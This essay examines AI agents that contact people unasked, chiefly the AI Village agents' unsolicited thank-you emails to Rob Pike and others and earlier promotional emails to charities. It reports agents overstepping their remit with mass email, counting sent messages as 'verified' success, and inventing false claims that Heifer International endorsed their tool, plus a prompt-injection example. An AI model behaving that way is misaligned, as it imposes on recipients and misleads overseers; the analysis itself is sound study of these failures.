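# AI agents that contact real people without being asked

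## What it means for an agent to contact someone unasked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns the model's text into actions, such as web searches, purchases and emails. Since 2025, agents have been sending people messages that nobody told the agents to send. On Christmas Day 2025, for example, Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, received a thank-you note from an agent whose only goal was to "do random acts of kindness" (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*).

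A message from an agent involves up to three parties. The operator sets up and runs the agent. The user is the person the agent works for, and is often also the operator. The recipient is the person the agent contacts, and is usually neither the operator nor the user. A message counts as unrequested contact when no operator or user told the agent to send it, even if it serves a goal they set. This definition does not depend on whether the recipient welcomes the message.

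### From model to agent

A model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. In a chat window, a person reads that text and decides what to do with it. Janelle Shane, on the blog AI Weirdness, describes an agent as a text generator whose output goes straight into another program.

Not every program of this kind leaves the next step open. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, separates workflows from agents in *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps and the model fills them in. In an agent, the model's own output determines which step comes next. If a workflow sends an email, some programmer wrote a step that sends email. An agent with the same mail account may never send one, or may send fifty, and its code will not show which. (Verbs such as "choose" and "decide" are shorthand for computation, a usage that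 Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, adopt for their survey of 30 widely used agents.)

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies pursue goals together. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes how the agents run in repeated rounds. Each round starts with a prompt. It opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the agent's situation, tools and current goal. Next come the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, followed by the latest chat messages, the agent's recent actions and the reasoning the model wrote as it took them. The model replies by naming one tool and what to do with it, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing certain words. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt.

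A model can take in only so much text at once, so after every 40 actions or so, a Village agent writes notes on what it should keep, and the next session begins from them. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that repeated summarizing preserves conclusions but drops the doubts attached to them.

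Limits can disappear in the same way. Willison (2026) reproduced a post in which Summer Yue described telling an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation, and the instruction was lost. "Ask me before you write to anyone" is the same kind of instruction. While it is in the prompt, it influences what the model produces, but it does not prevent the agent from sending a message.

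### Two ways for a message to get out

An agent can send email through a dedicated mail tool. The model writes a structured request with an address, a subject and a body, and a program sends the email. Many products call such a link to an outside service a connector. An agent can also use webmail as a person would, by opening the page in a browser, clicking the button for a new message, typing into the fields and clicking Send. Most Village agents use Gmail this way. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so the organisers gave it a script that reaches Gmail through typed commands. Some commercial products combine a browser with connectors, including the one described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

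Messages are easier to control when the agent sends them through a mail tool than when it uses the screen route. The operator can leave the mail tool out, log every use of it, or add an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person confirms. On the screen route, the agent sends an email with the same kind of click that closes a window, so a check has to recognise what the click will do. OpenAI describes such a check in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which states that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. Removing the agent's mail account does not close the screen route, since, as Willison points out, an agent with unrestricted use of a browser could register for a free webmail account.

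Emails to outsiders are probably a small part of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify close to a million individual tool calls by agents run by Anthropic's customers. The model judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. That figure covers all irreversible actions, not only emails, but agents take so many actions that even a small share is a large number.

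### Five things a person may or may not specify

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent with access to the firm's mail to find out why a chair order is late. The agent searches the mailbox and finds an order confirmation with a delivery date that has passed. It opens the tracking page, which is empty, and then finds the chief executive's name on the supplier's website. Up to this point it has only read things. It then uses the mail tool to send the chief executive an email at 11:40 at night, signed with the office manager's name. In the email, it claims that the delay has stopped work on a whole floor and that the firm is reviewing its suppliers.

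The manager asked the agent to find out the reason for the delay. The agent decided to contact someone, though the manager may have expected it to check the tracking page. It also chose the recipient, even though the order confirmation gave a sales desk's address. It wrote the message, which falsely claimed that work had stopped on a floor and included a threat the manager never made. The agent also chose when to send the message, leaving no draft for anyone to read first.

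These five items can come apart, and small changes in the request move them from one side to the other:

| | "Find out why the chair order is late" | "Ask the supplier why the chair order is late" | "Draft an email to the supplier's sales desk; I'll send it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Decision to contact someone | Agent | Manager | Manager |
| Recipient | Agent | Manager names the firm, agent picks the person | Manager |
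| Wording | Agent | Agent | Agent drafts, manager can change it |
| Moment of sending | Agent | Agent | Manager |

Only the first request can lead to unrequested contact in the strict sense. Under the second, the manager did order a message, so an agent that sent the same letter to the chief executive would have chosen the recipient badly. The last row matters more than its position suggests, because a person who controls when the message is sent can check the recipient and wording first and stop it.

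The first request arguably does ask for contact, but implicitly. People normally find out why an order is late by asking the supplier, and a human assistant who refused to do so without written permission would not be much use. Developers also build agents to fill in details that instructions leave out. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could handle under-specified instructions, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to supply missing details on its own while keeping its effects on the world under control.

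The dispute is therefore about which gaps an agent may fill. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing goals that their instructions neither state nor logically dictate. For example, a model that helps a user through a difficult situation with a peer may offer advice but must never message the peer on its own. The *Model Spec* also counts sending emails as a side effect, and it requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Under those rules, a polite question to the sales desk is defensible if the manager had accepted email as a means, but the letter to the chief executive is much harder to defend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these rules.

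*Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar example. A person asks an agent to "reduce customer churn" and is baffled when it starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. The agent had found that customers left more often when their sales representatives sat in a noisy area. Anthropic treats this as a transparency problem that an explanation from the agent would solve. An explanation helps the person who set the goal, but the facilities team still receives the message. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is more directly relevant to the five items. In its chapter *Avoiding harm*, Anthropic generally holds what a model does on its own judgement to a higher standard than what an operator or user explicitly requested.

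### Messages that somebody did ask for

Much of the machine-written mail that annoys people falls outside the definition. David Meerman Scott, a marketing author, received three emails within a week, each from a different Gmail account and each praising one of his books in detail. In *Hyper personalized agentic AI spam email at scale is here*, he says he suspects, but isn't certain, that an agent wrote them. If so, the person who ran the campaign set the goal, decided to contact strangers and chose what kind of strangers to contact, leaving only the wording to the machine. Such mail may be worse for the recipient than a stray thank-you note, but a person ordered it and can be held responsible for it.

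A message can be requested even if nobody is present when it is sent. Some business platforms start an agent whenever a new email arrives or a database changes, and nobody is involved while it runs. Anthropic rated automatically sending meeting reminders to participants among the most autonomous agent activities. Usually, though, somebody has decided beforehand that reminders should go out, to whom and when, and the agent only follows that schedule.

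Messages planted by a hostile outsider are harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a prompt injection as an attack in which a third party slips instructions into material the model reads, misleading it into doing something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's security team demonstrated this with its own browser agent. A planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. To the chief executive, this looks just like unrequested contact, and it meets the definition because no operator or user wanted the email. But the attacker chose the recipient and the message, and the remedy is better security. It makes sense to separate such attacks from cases in which the idea of writing to someone arose during the agent's own run.

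That distinction is harder to draw when the outside influence is friendly or accidental. Village agents browse the web and have email addresses, and strangers sometimes write to them with suggestions. For this reason, Binksmith says only that the agents' strategies are "probably" their own invention.

### Evidence that nobody asked

To show that a message was unrequested, someone has to prove that no instruction to send it existed. The known cases contain four kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

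A full transcript is the best evidence of whether an agent was asked to contact someone. It includes the system prompt, the notes from earlier sessions, every message from a person and every action, so a reader can check everywhere an instruction could be. For the note to Pike, Willison extracted the logs behind the Village's public replay page and found the search for the address, the subject line, the body and the click on Send as separate steps. A transcript without the system prompt is much weaker evidence, since the instruction may be there. Even a complete transcript has limits, because it can prove that an agent did something without showing whether the agent was right about the facts. Kozobarich observes that when Village agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, their logs proved only that the search had happened.

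Few people outside an experiment like the Village see such a record. Ten of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index give detailed traces of actions and visible reasoning. Even the company behind a model may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, and it cannot see whether a person reviews an action later.

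Operators know what they wrote into the prompt and can publish it. They also have reasons to distort their account, because saying "the agent did it by itself" shifts the blame and makes a better story. And they may come forward late or not at all. After an agent wrote to an academic named Shevlin about a recent paper, Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, took most of a month to come forward as the person behind it, according to Fast Company. In another case, an agent published an angry blog post about a programmer who had turned down its code. Someone who claimed to be the operator came forward after six days, denied having directed the attack, and supplied a copy of the prompt, as Shane reports on AI Weirdness. Nobody else could confirm that the agent had run on that prompt. Daniel Feenberg had already pointed out, in a reader comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), that outsiders who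 haven't seen the prompt do not know that an agent acted autonomously.

A user's screenshot, if genuine, is good evidence that an agent did something, but it usually reveals little about what came before. The user chose where to crop it, and it rarely includes the system prompt, the notes or what the user typed an hour earlier. Screenshots usually rank below the operator's account as evidence, but an uncropped image of the whole exchange is better evidence than a bare denial from an anonymous operator.

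The weakest evidence is the agent's own statement in the message, and often it is all the recipient has. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders called themselves autonomous AI agents. One email described the task and rules its sender said it had received. When a reader wondered whether a person was posing as a machine, Schneier answered "Possibly" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* and added that both messages read like AI text. Anyone can type "nobody told me to write this", and a model will write it if its operator tells it to, whether or not it is true.

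An agent that runs without any such order still can't reliably report its own history. It can report only the instructions that appear in its current prompt and notes, and those notes are summaries of summaries. Kozobarich found that when information is missing, an agent may invent a plausible explanation and treat it as fact. Better proof of identity would not solve this. ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the index that attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which websites can use to confirm where a request came from. A similar signature on an email would show which software sent it, but not who, if anyone, asked for it to be sent.

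## The AI Village thank-you emails of December 2025

The note to Rob Pike was one of many that agents in the AI Village sent that week. Others went to AI researchers, educators, craft bloggers and other programmers, most of whom had never been in touch with the project. The episode is unusually well documented because Sage, the nonprofit that runs the Village, publishes its instructions to the agents and logs of their actions.

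### How the Village runs

Sage, which Willison describes as loosely affiliated with the effective altruism movement, launched the Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Sage started the project because most tests of AI models measure narrow skills in controlled settings and do not show what an agent does with a computer, the internet and an open-ended goal such as raising money for charity.

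Each agent has its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google Workspace account (which includes Gmail) and a place in a shared group chat. Between April and December 2025, Sage ran 19 models from five companies on 16 goals. By December, ten agents were running for about four hours a day. Kozobarich counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day in 2026.

The goal changes every one to four weeks. AI Digest, Sage's website, lists the early ones. The first was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible, and the agents raised $1,984 in 38 days. Later goals included writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person, running rival merchandise stores, carrying out an experiment on human subjects and giving each other therapy. In some weeks the agents could do whatever they liked. Several of these goals required outsiders, such as guests for the event and participants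 for the experiment, so the agents had working email accounts long before they were asked to be kind.

In the first months, anyone watching could type into the group chat, and viewers helped the agents, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to the public in the summer of 2025. Since then, according to Binksmith, staff have typically sent one message at the start of a goal and one to four more during the week. That leaves few messages that could have contained an instruction to email somebody.

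### The kindness goal

Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, set the new goal in the group chat on Monday 22 December 2025. Press reports mostly quoted its short title, but AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives the whole message. Binksmith asked the ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. Sage wanted them to be kind to a variety of people, and an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. Binksmith also advised the agents to pursue many directions in parallel and to split up if they were all clustering on the same attempt. The message did not mention email, name recipients or set an upper limit.

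The condition about confirmation made contact with people very hard to avoid. A person can do something kind without the beneficiary finding out, such as fixing a fault in free software, but under Sage's rule such an act did not count until somebody had heard about it and said they liked it. Every act therefore needed a person who could receive a message and answer it. The agents could not meet people in person, and the public could no longer write in their chat, so the remaining channels were email, social media and sites where programmers share code. Because the agents were asked for both volume and variety, they had to repeat this process many times in five days and could not keep helping the same few followers of the project.

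The agents could have met the rule without writing to strangers. Tekofsky records that they also answered viewers' requests and gave technical support that week, in both cases to people who had approached them. The message would also have allowed the agents to announce that they were available and wait.

Of the five items in the chair-order example, Sage set the goal and went much of the way towards telling the agents to contact people. The agents chose to send unsolicited email, and they decided who would get it, how to word it, when to send it and how many people to send it to. The emails count as unrequested contact because nobody at Sage told an agent to thank a programmer by email, let alone to write to Pike. But they were less spontaneous than they seemed to people who had seen only the words "do random acts of kindness".

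Sage's rule also made mass email a poor strategy, because unanswered notes scored zero. GPT-5.2 sent a thank-you note to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing and data skills to researchers, with "no reply needed" in the subject line. This was considerate, but the email would count only if the Carpentries replied.

### Four days of email

The agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank members of the AI community, and Claude Opus 4.5 would thank maintainers of open-source software. Gemini 3 Pro set out to fix bugs in projects on GitHub. Opus sent its first email, to Denis Pushkarev, about 80 minutes after the agents received the goal. Pushkarev maintains core-js, a JavaScript library that many websites depend on. By the end of the day, Opus had sent 11 emails and Haiku had sent 24.

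These figures come from AI Digest's summary of the week. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the Village, wrote the summary, and Sage warns that it might contain inaccuracies.

The summary for 23 December lists 31 emails from Haiku, 12 from Opus, and 14 from a Claude Sonnet agent to craft bloggers. DeepSeek's agent had received a couple of replies overnight, one from Binksmith about a technical limitation and another from Isaac Druin with detailed feedback. Almost no one else replied, and the agents carried on as before.

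On Christmas Eve, Haiku wrote to Linux creator Linus Torvalds, JavaScript creator Brendan Eich and investor Paul Graham. The running total at the end of that day was 118 "verified acts". On Christmas Day, Haiku wrote to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton, and the total reached 157. By then the agents had received one confirmed warm reply, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who wrote about her chair-caning business.

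The agents used "verified" to mean that an email had been sent, which was much narrower than the confirmation Sage had asked for. They followed a procedure they called "Law M", and the logs of the Pike email show all of its steps. The agent checked that it had clicked Send and that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice. It then checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages and that the new email was at the top with the right time.

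The agents had good reason to check the Sent folder. Village agents had previously reported actions they never took, as Tekofsky describes, and an agent clicking through a webmail page can easily mistake a draft for a sent email. But the check established only that an email had been sent, not that the recipient appreciated it. The Sent folder gave a result within seconds, while a recipient might answer days later or never. The agents ended up counting the step they could complete by themselves. Under the rule in Sage's message, the score on Christmas Day was much closer to 1 than to 157.

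Even the figure of 157 is uncertain. According to the summary's opening, the agents sent hundreds of emails, which fits a total of 157 acts only if that total is Haiku's alone. The wording doesn't make clear whether it covers Haiku or all the agents. The total may also include messages that no human received, since one agent announced that it had finished appreciating all nine of its teammates, which were other AI agents. The summary's figures for particular agents on the first two days add up to 92 emails, if each figure covers one day. Sage has since released more than a year of full transcripts to researchers, who could use them to settle the count.

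### The note to Rob Pike

Willison's extract from the logs covers the most famous of the emails, so readers don't have to rely on the summary for it. The extract contains four entries that the Opus agent wrote on Christmas Day, with a little under six minutes between the first and the last.

At 18:37 UTC, the agent recorded that it had found Pike's address in public code records and typed it into the "To" field. It described Pike as a legendary figure and listed some of his work. Its session then ended, and it started another. By 18:39 it had added the subject line, "Thank You for Go, Plan 9, UTF-8, and Decades of Unix Innovation", but no text. By 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs but had not yet clicked Send. At 18:43 it reported that it had sent the email and that every step of the sending check had succeeded.

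The screenshot Pike posted shows that the email arrived at 5:43 a.m., which is the same minute as in the sender's record on a clock eleven hours ahead of UTC. The recipient's and sender's records rarely match in cases of this kind.

In all four entries, the agent tracks the remaining steps (address, subject, body, send, check) but never mentions whether Pike would want the email. Each new session began with a note that the task was unfinished, so the only open question was how to finish it. The complete text sat unsent for about a minute between the last two entries. A person could have read it then, but the agent had no instruction to wait for someone to do so.

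The email was polite and fairly generic. It thanked Pike for the Go language, the Plan 9 operating system, the UTF-8 text encoding, two text editors and his books with Brian Kernighan. It ended by praising him for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", followed by the name and web address of the AI Village. Below that was a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system, that all conversations with it are published online by default, and that he should not share anything he wanted to keep private.

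The email did disclose what had sent it, but the notice meant that anyone who replied, even just to ask the agent to stop, had to accept that the reply would probably become public. The signature also led people to blame Anthropic. Willison noticed people who were outraged at the company for emailing Pike, although it had only made the model and had no part in running the experiment.

Pike was the third recipient that morning. The agent had written to Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of C#, at 10:14 Pacific time and to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28. It finished with Pike at 10:43. Its candidates for the next email included Eich and Torvalds, but according to the summary, Haiku had written to both the day before. The agents were close to thanking the same people twice, despite Sage's advice to spread out.

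### How the recipients reacted

Pike posted the screenshot on Bluesky with a message full of expletives, adding that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Most of the message criticized the AI industry for spending trillions on "toxic, unrecyclable equipment" and damaging society, yet taking the time to have its machines thank him for striving for simpler software. The post received 6,900 likes. Slashdot's *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* quotes a further comment in which he complained that companies had trained their models partly on his work without attribution or compensation.

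Two other programmers wrote back to the agents. Dan Abramov, known for his work on the React library, asked the Opus agent to tell the entire Village that spamming people is not kindness, and to confirm that it had raised the subject. Van Rossum replied only "Stop."

Rich Hickey, who created the Clojure language, received a similar email at Christmas, signed "Claude Haiku 4.5". The signature and date fit the Village, though Hickey does not name the sender's project. Hickey answered with *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic letter of thanks to the AI industry. The letter mostly lists grievances, but it ends with an argument about email. Hickey expects agents to flood the channels that people still use to reach each other. Every message from someone not in the same room would then be suspect, and people would have to spend their time filtering.

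In the 1980s, Pike himself designed a program, Mark V. Shaney, that posted machine-written text to a discussion group for single people on Usenet, an early network of such groups. Bruce Ellis wrote the program, using code by Don P. Mitchell. It recorded every run of three consecutive words in existing posts. To write, it started with two words, added a third that had followed them somewhere in those posts, and repeated the step with the newest two words. The results were grammatical in places and made very little sense, but many readers took Shaney for a real person. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to Pike's reaction and mentions the program "in fairness".

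The comparison is fair up to a point. In both cases, people spent time reading machine-generated text they hadn't agreed to receive. Shaney was arguably worse in one respect, because its posts did not reveal that a program had written them, whereas the email to Pike did. But Shaney's creators chose the discussion group themselves, and its members could skip the posts, while the email went to a private address that an agent had looked up. Pike's prank also doesn't justify writing to Abramov or van Rossum.

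### How the emails stopped

The recorded times do not support the summary's order of events, in which the agents receive the two complaints on Christmas Day, Binksmith makes a rule the next day, and the agents respond with impressive speed. The summary dates the discovery of the complaints to 18:10 UTC on 25 December, but the Opus agent's log shows that it emailed van Rossum at 10:28 Pacific time, which is 18:28 UTC. Unless another agent had written to him earlier, these times put his complaint before the email that prompted it. The agent that found the complaints also wrote that they "absolutely" validated "Adam's new policy", so the policy must already have existed.

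The entry most likely dates from 26 December, ten minutes after that day's session began with Binksmith's new rule. If so, the agents stopped because their operator told them to, and they read the complaints afterwards. In that case, the episode isn't evidence that agents correct themselves when recipients object.

The rule barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents accepted it at once and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. These usually take the form of pull requests, proposed code changes that a project's maintainer has to read, test and accept or refuse, which takes much more of a stranger's time than reading a thank-you note. The agents had followed the rule about email without applying the reason for it to GitHub. Thirty-seven minutes after the session began, Binksmith extended the ban to pull requests and comments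 there.

After the second instruction, several agents wrote a guide to "pull-based, consent-centric kindness", with technical appendices and a decision tree for judging whether a kind act was welcome. GPT-5.1 contributed the line "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile", which matches the objection that Abramov and van Rossum had made. The line does not show how GPT-5.1 would behave under a new goal once the guide was no longer in its notes.

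Atlas Goldberg, a human who had approached the Opus agent for an interview, suggested a practical alternative, a website where people could ask for help. Within hours the agents built a working web form with consent checkboxes and a limit on how often anyone could submit it. They then sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval and spent the rest of the session checking Gmail for a reply that did not come. An earlier version of the summary, which Slashdot preserved, calls the result a platform "that nobody asked for".

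### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Willison published his investigation on 26 December and argued that Sage should not have allowed the emails at all. Sage had already published a blog post about its agents' earlier emails to charities and journalists, which focused on the false statements in them. Willison thought this missed the point because agents will obviously make mistakes, and Sage's fault was letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He wrote that choosing to contact a stranger and take up some of their time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

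The Pike email is a good test of this position because it contained no obvious falsehood, and neither Pike nor the two programmers who wrote back complained about an error. If accuracy were all that mattered, an accurate thank-you note would have been harmless, but the recipients clearly did not experience it that way.

Having a person decide whether to send an email does not guarantee restraint. People decided to send nearly all the spam in history, and one Slashdot commenter describes a university inbox full of invitations to obscure conferences and journals. But a person who decides to send an email normally has to spend time on it. A commenter in a Hacker News thread opened by the user suralind complained that senders hand the writing to a machine because it isn't worth their own time, yet still expect the recipient to read it personally. Someone who had to spend a quarter of an hour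 on each note would write only to a few people they wanted to thank. The Opus agent also spent about a quarter of an hour on each note, but it took up no person's time, so nothing encouraged the agent to be selective.

Two Hacker News commenters also disagree about whether a human decision was behind the email. One, in a second thread, insists that no AI sent it, that the people who run Sage did so using a tool, and that nobody can disclaim that. The other, in the first thread, says the email had "basically zero human involvement". Both have a point, because they are talking about different decisions. Sage's staff chose to run agents with email accounts, and their message defined success as getting a reply from a human. They are responsible for what followed. But nobody at Sage considered whether Rob Pike should receive an email.

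Willison's principle has little effect unless it applies to that second decision. If a person only had to decide that the agents should contact some strangers, Sage's kickoff message would nearly satisfy it. A stricter reading requires a person to know who will receive a message, and roughly what it will contain, before the agent sends it. This is demanding for an agent that sends many emails, but a person could meet the requirement by approving a list of recipients and a text together.

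Binksmith replied on Twitter, and Willison added the reply to his post. Binksmith wrote that the Village tests how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that each agent has a Google account because these tasks require interacting with the real world. He said the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not really dealt with the question. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt earlier, when the agents began writing to organisations while pursuing the goal of reducing global poverty. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* also quotes Binksmith defending the observation of agents with open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important".

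Agents do need email addresses to register with a printing service or answer a customer, and removing them would end much of the research. But an agent can have an address without being free to write to anybody, and Sage has since kept the accounts while restricting unsolicited messages. The kindness goal also did not involve a shop or an event. The agents mainly needed other people that week to confirm that they had been kind, and that need came from Sage's own scoring rule.

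A rough calculation supports Binksmith on the amount of time lost. If all 157 acts were emails to strangers and each took a minute to read, the campaign took up a little over two and a half hours of people's time. One Hacker News commenter makes the same case from the recipient's side, noting that the emails didn't sell or ask for anything, and finds the public shaming of Sage's staff disproportionate. That seems about right as an assessment of the damage this one project did.

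This argument is less convincing as a defence of the practice. Abramov lost more than a minute, since he wrote a reply and asked for a follow-up. Pike's anger had little to do with time. Hickey's argument concerns what happens when many operators do the same, which becomes likely when the burden of each email is small. The benefits were also small, with one warm reply from 157 attempts, even if some of the recipients who didn't reply were pleased.

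Binksmith's reply is weakest where he says that Sage had not yet dealt with the problem. Sage published its account of the earlier emails on 21 November, a month before the kindness goal, yet the message of 22 December still placed no limit on contacting strangers. In a review written a few days later, Tekofsky acknowledges that Sage could have foreseen events like these, but maintains that it is hard to predict how severe a particular failure will be.

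Tekofsky describes the Village as an "existence proof" rather than a controlled experiment. Each model runs as a single copy with a single memory, so the kindness week shows that agents can respond to such a goal with mass email, but not how often they would. Sage could have learned this without any emails being delivered, because the logs already recorded the agents counting sent messages and staying optimistic when no one replied. The logs lacked only the recipients' reaction, which Binksmith said was more negative than Sage had predicted. Sage could have asked for volunteers first, but it got that information from people who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

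## Promotional emails with false claims to charities and journalists

The AI Village agents had emailed strangers in bulk in two campaigns that autumn, before the kindness week, and nobody at Sage had told them to. The emails promoted things the agents had built, and most contained false statements. Tekofsky estimates in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four agents running Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks.

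### From a goal to a mailing list

On 20 October 2025 Binksmith gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" and encouraged them to work only on that. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reproduces his message, which did not mention email, charities or software. The agents began sending mass email after a series of steps, each of which made some sense given the one before.

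The agents first built a website that tells people which government benefits they may qualify for. After days of failed attempts to publish it, Opus 4.1 got its own version online, covering more than 15 programmes in six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on the discussion site Reddit, with a different text for each forum, but Reddit blocked traffic from their computers. Grok 4 asked for a human to post on the agents' behalf, but the next day they learned that there might be no human helpers. Three agents then tried Reddit again themselves and were blocked again. Gemini 2.5 Pro then told the others to give up on Reddit and email charities instead.

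By the end of the day, the agents had emailed more than 50 organisations. Gmail was the only channel they had tried that sent their messages without anyone's help or permission. Reddit had a filter, and a human helper could have refused to help.

When the agents got no replies, they wrote to about 20 more organisations the next day. They also sent follow-ups with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline, though the charities had never asked for the tool. By 30 October they had contacted every organisation on their tracking sheet.

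The second campaign began on 3 November, when Sage gave the agents the goal "Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle". The agents built a copy of Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort 16 words into four groups, and spent the first week getting it to run. They then received advice to stop waiting and focus on making the game popular. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they sent between 120 and 150 emails over the next five days to game reviewers, schools, technology publications and hospital staff wellness programmes.

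A popular game needs players, so this goal involved outsiders from the start, and the advice pushed the agents further towards them. But emailing hospitals about a word puzzle seems to have been the agents' own idea.

### How many emails arrived

Tekofsky writes that the agents invented most of the addresses and that only a few dozen emails reached a person. Her post originally said the agents "sent" about 300 emails, and Willison quoted that wording in December. The post now says they "attempted to send" them.

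The agents themselves recorded much higher figures. By their count, all 60 of Haiku's emails to healthcare organisations arrived, as did 23 of the 29 that Opus sent to technology and gaming contacts. That makes 83 recorded arrivals from these two batches alone, both from one of the two campaigns.

The agents counted an email as delivered if no error notice came back. They favoured addresses that combined "wellness@" with an organisation's web domain, and a mail server may accept a message to such an address even if nobody reads it. Tekofsky doesn't explain how she arrived at a few dozen, but her figure is more believable than one based on the absence of error notices. The agents made much the same mistake in December, when they counted sent emails as verified acts of kindness.

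The visitor numbers for the game also suggest that few people read the emails. The site had 25 visitors by the end of the campaign, and the agents attributed about half of them, 11 to 14 people, to email. The agents also reported that 29% of the healthcare emails had led to a click. If that rate refers to Haiku's 60 emails, it implies about 17 visitors, which is more than the agents attributed to all their emails.

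Many people never received these messages because the agents had invented the addresses. This protection was already weakening by December, when Opus 4.5 found Rob Pike's real address in public code records. Agents that invent fewer addresses will reach more of the people they write to.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

Heifer International, which works with farming communities, was the only charity that gave the agents a real answer. Two of its representatives replied, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

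Opus correctly understood the reply it received. In its reply to Sonnet 4.5, Heifer said only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet acknowledged in its written reasoning that Heifer had declined, but added that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". The reply was not evidence of this, since Heifer could have turned down an unsolicited offer without opening the link.

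At this stage, Sonnet still told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool, but it said Heifer had also "validated" it and that this gave them "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. The other agents had not seen Heifer's reply and accepted Sonnet's account. A similar thing had happened in the spring, when o3 imagined a contact list of 93 people. Tekofsky recounts in her review of the year that every agent came to believe the list existed, and that they lost more than eight hours to it.

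The agents then carried the claim from one session to the next in their notes. An agent could record another agent's remark from the chat beside things it had seen for itself. "Heifer social proof" was also a convenient phrase for anyone writing a promotional email.

Over dozens of emails, the phrase turned into specific claims:

| Agent | What it told other organisations | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
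| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" | Heifer had declined it |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had tested how fast it loaded | o3 had run the test |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer's Senior Director had tested it | Heifer had not reported any test |
| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more charities were joining | No other charity had given a real answer |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes | Heifer had made no such comment |
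| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had "validated" it and was "deploying globally" | Opus had its own refusal from Heifer |

The claim about loading speed went to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. It was based on a real test, but the email credited the test to the wrong party. The claim about addiction recovery was not based on any real test.

A milder version of the error appears in the project's public history, where AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal says Heifer "at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had first misread the refusal, wrote the summary.

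Tekofsky's post shows the emails, notes and reasoning behind most of these steps, and researchers can now check them against the transcripts that Binksmith announced. It is less clear who read the false claims, because many of the addresses did not exist. Heifer was affected either way, because its staff answered two unsolicited emails and the agents then used its name to promote the product it had turned down.

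### Whether the agents lied

Most people use the word "lie" to mean a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. The emails certainly contained false claims, but it is much harder to establish whether the agents believed the claims were false and wanted the recipients to believe them. Opus 4.1 is the most interesting case.

Its notes, which were part of every prompt, contained both the refusal it had received from Heifer and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found nothing else in them that would explain its emails. She suggests "doublethink" as the explanation, meaning that a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing the conflict.

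However, the two notes did not strictly contradict each other. Different people at Heifer had answered different agents, so for all Opus knew, one had refused and the other had been impressed. In that case, an email that mentioned social proof was careless, because it left out a refusal Opus knew about, but Opus could have been repeating a colleague's report in good faith. The claim that Heifer was "deploying globally" is harder to excuse. Neither note supported it, so Opus must have added it while writing.

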